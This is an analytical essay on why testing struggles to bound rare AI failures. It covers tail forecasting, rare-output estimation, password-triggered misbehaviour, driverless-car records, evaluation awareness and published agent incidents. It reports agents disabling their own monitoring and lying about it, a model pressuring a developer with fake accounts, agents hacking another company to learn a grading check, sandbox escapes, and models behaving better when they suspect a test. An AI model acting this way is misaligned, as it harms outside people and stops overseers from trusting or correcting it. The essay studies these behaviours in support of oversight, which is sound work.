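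Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If both figures for the new method cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous error for an overseer deciding on a release, and the new method did so 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler one.

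Errors were smaller in some other tests. When the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time.

All of these forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They also reach at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Forecasting a day's traffic of a billion queries from a test of 1,000 means extending the line over six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for larger deployments, but they could not check this because they would have had to generate the millions or billions of queries themselves.

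### Why a password escapes the forecast

For the password policy, p is 1 on the password and 0 on every other string. When p = 0, the score is minus infinity, so if a test misses the password, the overseer has no finite scores to fit a line to.

Suppose each ordinary string also has its own tiny chance of producing an unsafe response. The overseer can now make a forecast by fitting a line to the ten highest scores from 1,000 random strings. But the chance that those strings include the password is less than 1 in 1,000. If they don't include it, the scores and the forecast are the same whether or not the policy has a password. The forecast may give the worst string in a million a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an unsafe response, even though the password produces one every time.

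Extreme value theory still holds here, but it describes sufficiently large samples. A sample of 1,000 is too small for this policy because the top of the distribution is a single string in a million that has nothing in common with the next highest. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the extreme tail. An overseer who has only the test scores can't tell whether the test was too small.

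The method should work better for a trigger that inputs can partly match. For example, if a model gives dangerous instructions when a request sounds enough like a chemistry exam, requests that sound somewhat like one will probably have higher elicitation probabilities, and the fitted line will reflect them.

### Estimating rare outputs from activations

An overseer with white-box access might estimate the probability of a rare output without ever seeing it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, made the first systematic attempt with language models. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words. For each combination of model and input type, they chose tokens that the model outputs on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. They established the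 true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times, and limited the estimation methods to 65,536 runs.

One type of method searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for how unlikely those inputs are. The other type extrapolates from activations. Wu and Hilton's main method of the second type takes the activations at the end of the network for many random inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Finally, it counts how many of these would produce the token.

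Both types of method beat random sampling, and searching for inputs did best. However, before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an overseer would not know. They did this partly because their measure of error is infinite for an estimate of zero.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a measure that needs no such adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no suitable input and returned zero. Wu and Hilton's activation method never returned zero, but it overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu proposed a third method that works in stages. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If it keeps a tenth of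 the activations each time and the token appears after eight rounds, the estimate is one in 100 million.

When over- and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Wu and Hilton's activation method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the older method did better because it tends to overestimate. The new method also relies on an assumption about the tail, because it must assume a distribution for the activations to make the copies. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tail of that distribution.

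Other work from 2026 goes beyond single tokens. Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model will give a harmful reply to a particular prompt, and Dorman and colleagues study rare events in complete texts. The benchmark that Wu and Hilton started still covers only models with up to four layers and single-token outputs, which is far from an agent that carries out a harmful plan over hundreds of steps.

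Wu and Hilton hope that such methods could eventually expose a model that misbehaves only outside tests. An overseer would choose a distribution broad enough to include every input the model might receive in use, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output. For a password, success would depend on which activations the method examines. If only the output of the single-unit password check reaches the end of the network, the final activations are the same for every string except the password, so they give the method nothing to extrapolate from. Before the ReLU step, the unit's total is 1 minus the number of wrong bits. An overseer who examined that total and treated the bits as independent would get the right probability, one in 1,048,576, without trying the password.

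This approach also fails on a cryptographic check. In an example from Wu and Hilton, a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can find an input that produces a given code, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of the code's probability, about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. The same reasoning fails for the two networks that compare a pseudorandom generator's 400-bit output with a stored target. It gives a 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰ probability of misbehavior for both, although the one with a secret password misbehaves on at least 1 in 2²⁰⁰ inputs and the other almost certainly never does.

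## Evidence from systems in use

Self-driving cars show how the sampling theory works in practice, because they have a long public record and most of their serious failures are easy to recognize. Language models and agents produce far more data, but companies keep most of it private, and nobody can check all of it for failures.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. They used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports, so the chance of a death on any one mile is p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. If the miles are independent, the rule of three gives the distance m that a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its own rate is no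 higher:

m ≈ ln 20 / p ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. If one person died along the way, that distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20 percent improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 55 fatal accidents, and cars 20 percent safer would have about 44. A count of 44 typically varies by about its square root, 6.6, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to distinguish from chance. The paper criticizes this method for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes.

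Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't establish a self-driving car's safety before release, because existing fleets would need decades or even centuries to drive enough miles.

### What Waymo's record settled

Waymo, a driverless taxi service, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure, but how much the record proves depends on the type of harm.

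| Event | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

The first two rates are Waymo's estimates for human drivers on the kinds of street its cars use, and the third is the national rate. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, a reduction of 82 percent, which is too large to be chance. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58. But even if none of those three had killed anyone, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly above the rate for human drivers.

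The comparison also depends on where the cars drive. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a fleet that moved from one city to the other could seem to get better or worse even if its driving stayed the same. Waymo therefore adjusts the human rates to match the areas where its cars drive most. It also corrects the injury rate for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that human drivers don't report, but it doesn't make this correction for the most serious crashes.

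An outside check supports the overall result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It examined 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and estimated that only 22 percent were serious enough for a police report. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars in driverless operation, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. That was 68 percent fewer per mile than for human drivers, although Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) adds that the rate in Austin was higher than the human one. Waymo's own later figures show 84 percent fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two Austin results don't contradict each other, because they cover different crashes and years, but they show that an average over several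 cities guarantees little about any one of them.

### A closed freeway

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, as Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

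Nobody could have predicted this from the crash statistics. Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, so the headline comparison with human drivers does not cover freeway driving. Even if it had, the incidents would not have changed the injury rate, because nobody was hurt. An overseer who measures one kind of failure precisely can still miss another kind that regulators care about.

The closure is also evidence against treating miles as independent. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake when they encounter an unusual sign, whereas human drivers make different ones. A single odd situation can therefore cause many failures at once, and the 271 million miles contain far fewer independent tests of rare situations than the same number of independent miles would.

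### Models that suspect a test

A car's crash rate is informative partly because counting crashes should not change how the car drives. But language models increasingly detect when they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported signs of this awareness in 1 to 2 percent of cases for Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and in 20.6 percent for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning.

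How often a model mentions being tested can be a misleading measure of how often it recognizes a test. According to IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations at a higher rate than its predecessor's 72 percent, but it mentioned being tested in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. An overseer who counted only these mentions would have concluded that the model was recognizing tests less often.

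By December 2026, models in some tests almost always suspected that they were being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. AISI discusses the wider trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

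In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running software) in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. But its output expressed suspicion of being tested more often than that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

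How much these suspicions matter depends on the rate of suspicion in real use, which neither test measured. If Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96 percent of its real tasks, the suspicion would hardly distinguish tests from real use. If the rate in real use were 10 percent, the total variation distance between tests and real use would be at least 0.86. If the same figures held for Anthropic's sandbox tests, a failure rate of 3.1 percent there would be compatible with a rate of 89 percent in real use. The 89 percent figure is a worst case, not evidence of what the model actually does.

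The drop from 39 to 3.1 percent may have occurred because the newer model learned to respect the sandbox, or because it learned to recognize the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much each explanation accounts for better behavior in newer models, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). More tests of the same kind can't settle this, but experiments that change whether models suspect a test can help. Hobbhahn reports that removing models' awareness of a test increased covert harmful behavior, and that adding awareness reduced it. Those models' test scores therefore made their behavior look better than it would have been if they hadn't suspected a test.

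Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

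Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers not to discount bad behavior when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their experiments give a good reason for this, since a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones will harm them in deployment too. Evaluation awareness is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt a good test result than a bad one.

### Agents that misbehaved

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one case, an agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Four days later, OpenAI described two more cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their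 own monitoring* (2026).

Some of this behavior had appeared in earlier tests. In December 2024, Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that OpenAI's o1 model sometimes tried to switch off its oversight in constructed scenarios and usually denied it when questioned. The two monitoring cases repeat that pattern. The tests showed that such models can interfere with oversight, but because the scenarios were artificial, the results can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in ordinary work.

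The attack on Hugging Face began inside an evaluation called ExploitGym, which has 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied about 1,300 transcripts and found that the agents had broken in to learn about a grading check that OpenAI never ran. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarizes METR's investigation and the public account of the episode. Hobbhahn had already described models searching for files with names such as "grader.py" during tests in 2025. This behavior was therefore known, but nobody had predicted from it that agents would attack another company to find out how they would be graded.

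Better inference from tests might not have prevented the attack. Monitors that read the agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but they were not running during these evaluations. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The behavior in this case had appeared much earlier in development.

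Cyber evaluations have shown that agents can break into computer systems. But a test that instructs an agent to attack can't show whether the agent will attack when nobody wants it to.

### How incidents come to light

Published incidents are a selected sample, because someone has to notice the behavior, recognize it as a failure and decide to disclose it. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the breach happened in June but the Australian government did not hear of it until September.

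Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that the number of incidents found depends on which transcripts are searched. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Only while assembling material for METR did Anthropic notice that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case, from January 2026.

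Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than a list of incidents compiled without a search, but the scan could still have missed a substantial share of cases. A scan that detects only 47 percent of such incidents would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of finding all four known ones.

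The incident counts don't give a failure rate for the model in use. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second figure is much lower mostly because few of the additional transcripts showed any sign of internet access, so the model had little chance to cause this kind of harm in them. To estimate the failure rate in use, an overseer would need to know how many real tasks present a similar opportunity. The incidents are also clustered, since all four occurred in evaluations from one partner, where a configuration error had connected the model to the internet after it had been told that it was in a simulation.

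OpenAI's 19 cases have the same limitation. They prove that certain behavior occurs, but readers can't tell whether it is common or becoming more common without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out and what share of them somebody checked. If two companies have equally bad agents, the one that searches harder for incidents will publish more of them.

### What METR's agreement rested on

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developer did not intend. The report distinguishes misalignment that pervades a model's behavior from misalignment that only certain contexts trigger. Ordinary sampling has a fair chance of finding the first kind, unless the model hides it. Anthropic lists as a limitation that some forms of the second kind may be harder to find and more harmful than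 it expects. It also concedes that evaluation awareness (models recognizing that they are being tested) may be more common than it believes.

METR published an assessment of this argument in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

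Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

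An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited is hard to verify, because a model that hides an ability looks like one that lacks it. Anthropic first claims in the report that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This is easier to believe of general competence than of one specialized skill, because a model hiding general competence would have to underperform consistently in training and in millions of real tasks, not just in a few tests. The argument also stops working once models become capable enough, and the overseer then needs the evidence about alignment that Jurkovic and colleagues found inadequate.

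### Assessors inside the companies

In the October review, an outsider worked from a developer's own report. Companies have since begun to give some outsiders internal access. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto their reports.

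OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The company can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

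| Assessor and company | Team or duration | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks from Anthropic's models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on graded tasks |

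Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's team will look at training, evaluations and OpenAI's internal use of its models, and may publicly explain the limits on the team's work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the narrower task of reviewing the tests.

On-site access differs from the usual white-box access because the most useful material may be outside the model. Logs of internal use are samples from a real deployment distribution, which outside testers normally lack. Early versions of a model can reveal behavior that later training hides. An on-site assessor can also check whether the monitors are on, which analyzing the weights would not show.

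METR's first assessment under the new terms at Anthropic suggests that deeper access can make a conclusion more precise. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

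However, readers can't check all of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even the people who saw it were therefore left with some uncertainty.

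Embedded assessors also lack the answer key that researchers have when they run an auditing game, so if an assessor finds nothing wrong, nobody can yet look up whether that was correct. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

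### A policy that keeps changing

METR published its conclusions about the July 15 models nearly four months after that date. Developers release new models faster than that, and transcripts of an old model's behavior are only indirect evidence about a new one. This is one reason METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes periodic assessments of a whole company as more promising than assessing a single model at its release.

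A deployed system can also change while its weights stay the same. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write its behavior as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the scaffolding around it, such as prompts, memory and tools, and C is the context, including the users and the people who supervise the system. In their example, two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies first. The first system answers at once, and the second holds back until it has the information. A test of the model alone can't show which clinic has the safer system.

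The paper's argument is weaker than its title suggests. Prompts, memory contents and tool results are all inputs to the model. An overseer who fully knew the model's policy could therefore work out what it would do inside any known scaffold, and one who only has a copy of the model can run it inside the clinic's scaffold. The obstacle is that the overseer doesn't know which scaffolds people will build, and standard benchmarks cover only a few.

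A scaffold's effect on one model may not carry over to another. Vishwarupe and colleagues compared three leading models under four scaffolds, using 180 transcripts. One scaffold, which instructed the model to help users check its answers, raised one model's score for this behavior to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. A developer who replaces the model and keeps the old safety prompt therefore has to test the new combination.

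Chatbot developers can collect fresh data quickly after each change. If 3 million random queries produce no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below one in a million, and a service with a billion queries a day receives that many in under five minutes. Judging the replies takes much longer. At one minute each, 3 million replies would keep 25 people busy for a year, so developers leave most of this work to other models, which also make mistakes. Waymo's injury crashes are hard to overlook, but its 271 million miles of driving took years to collect, and the software has changed since the first of those miles.
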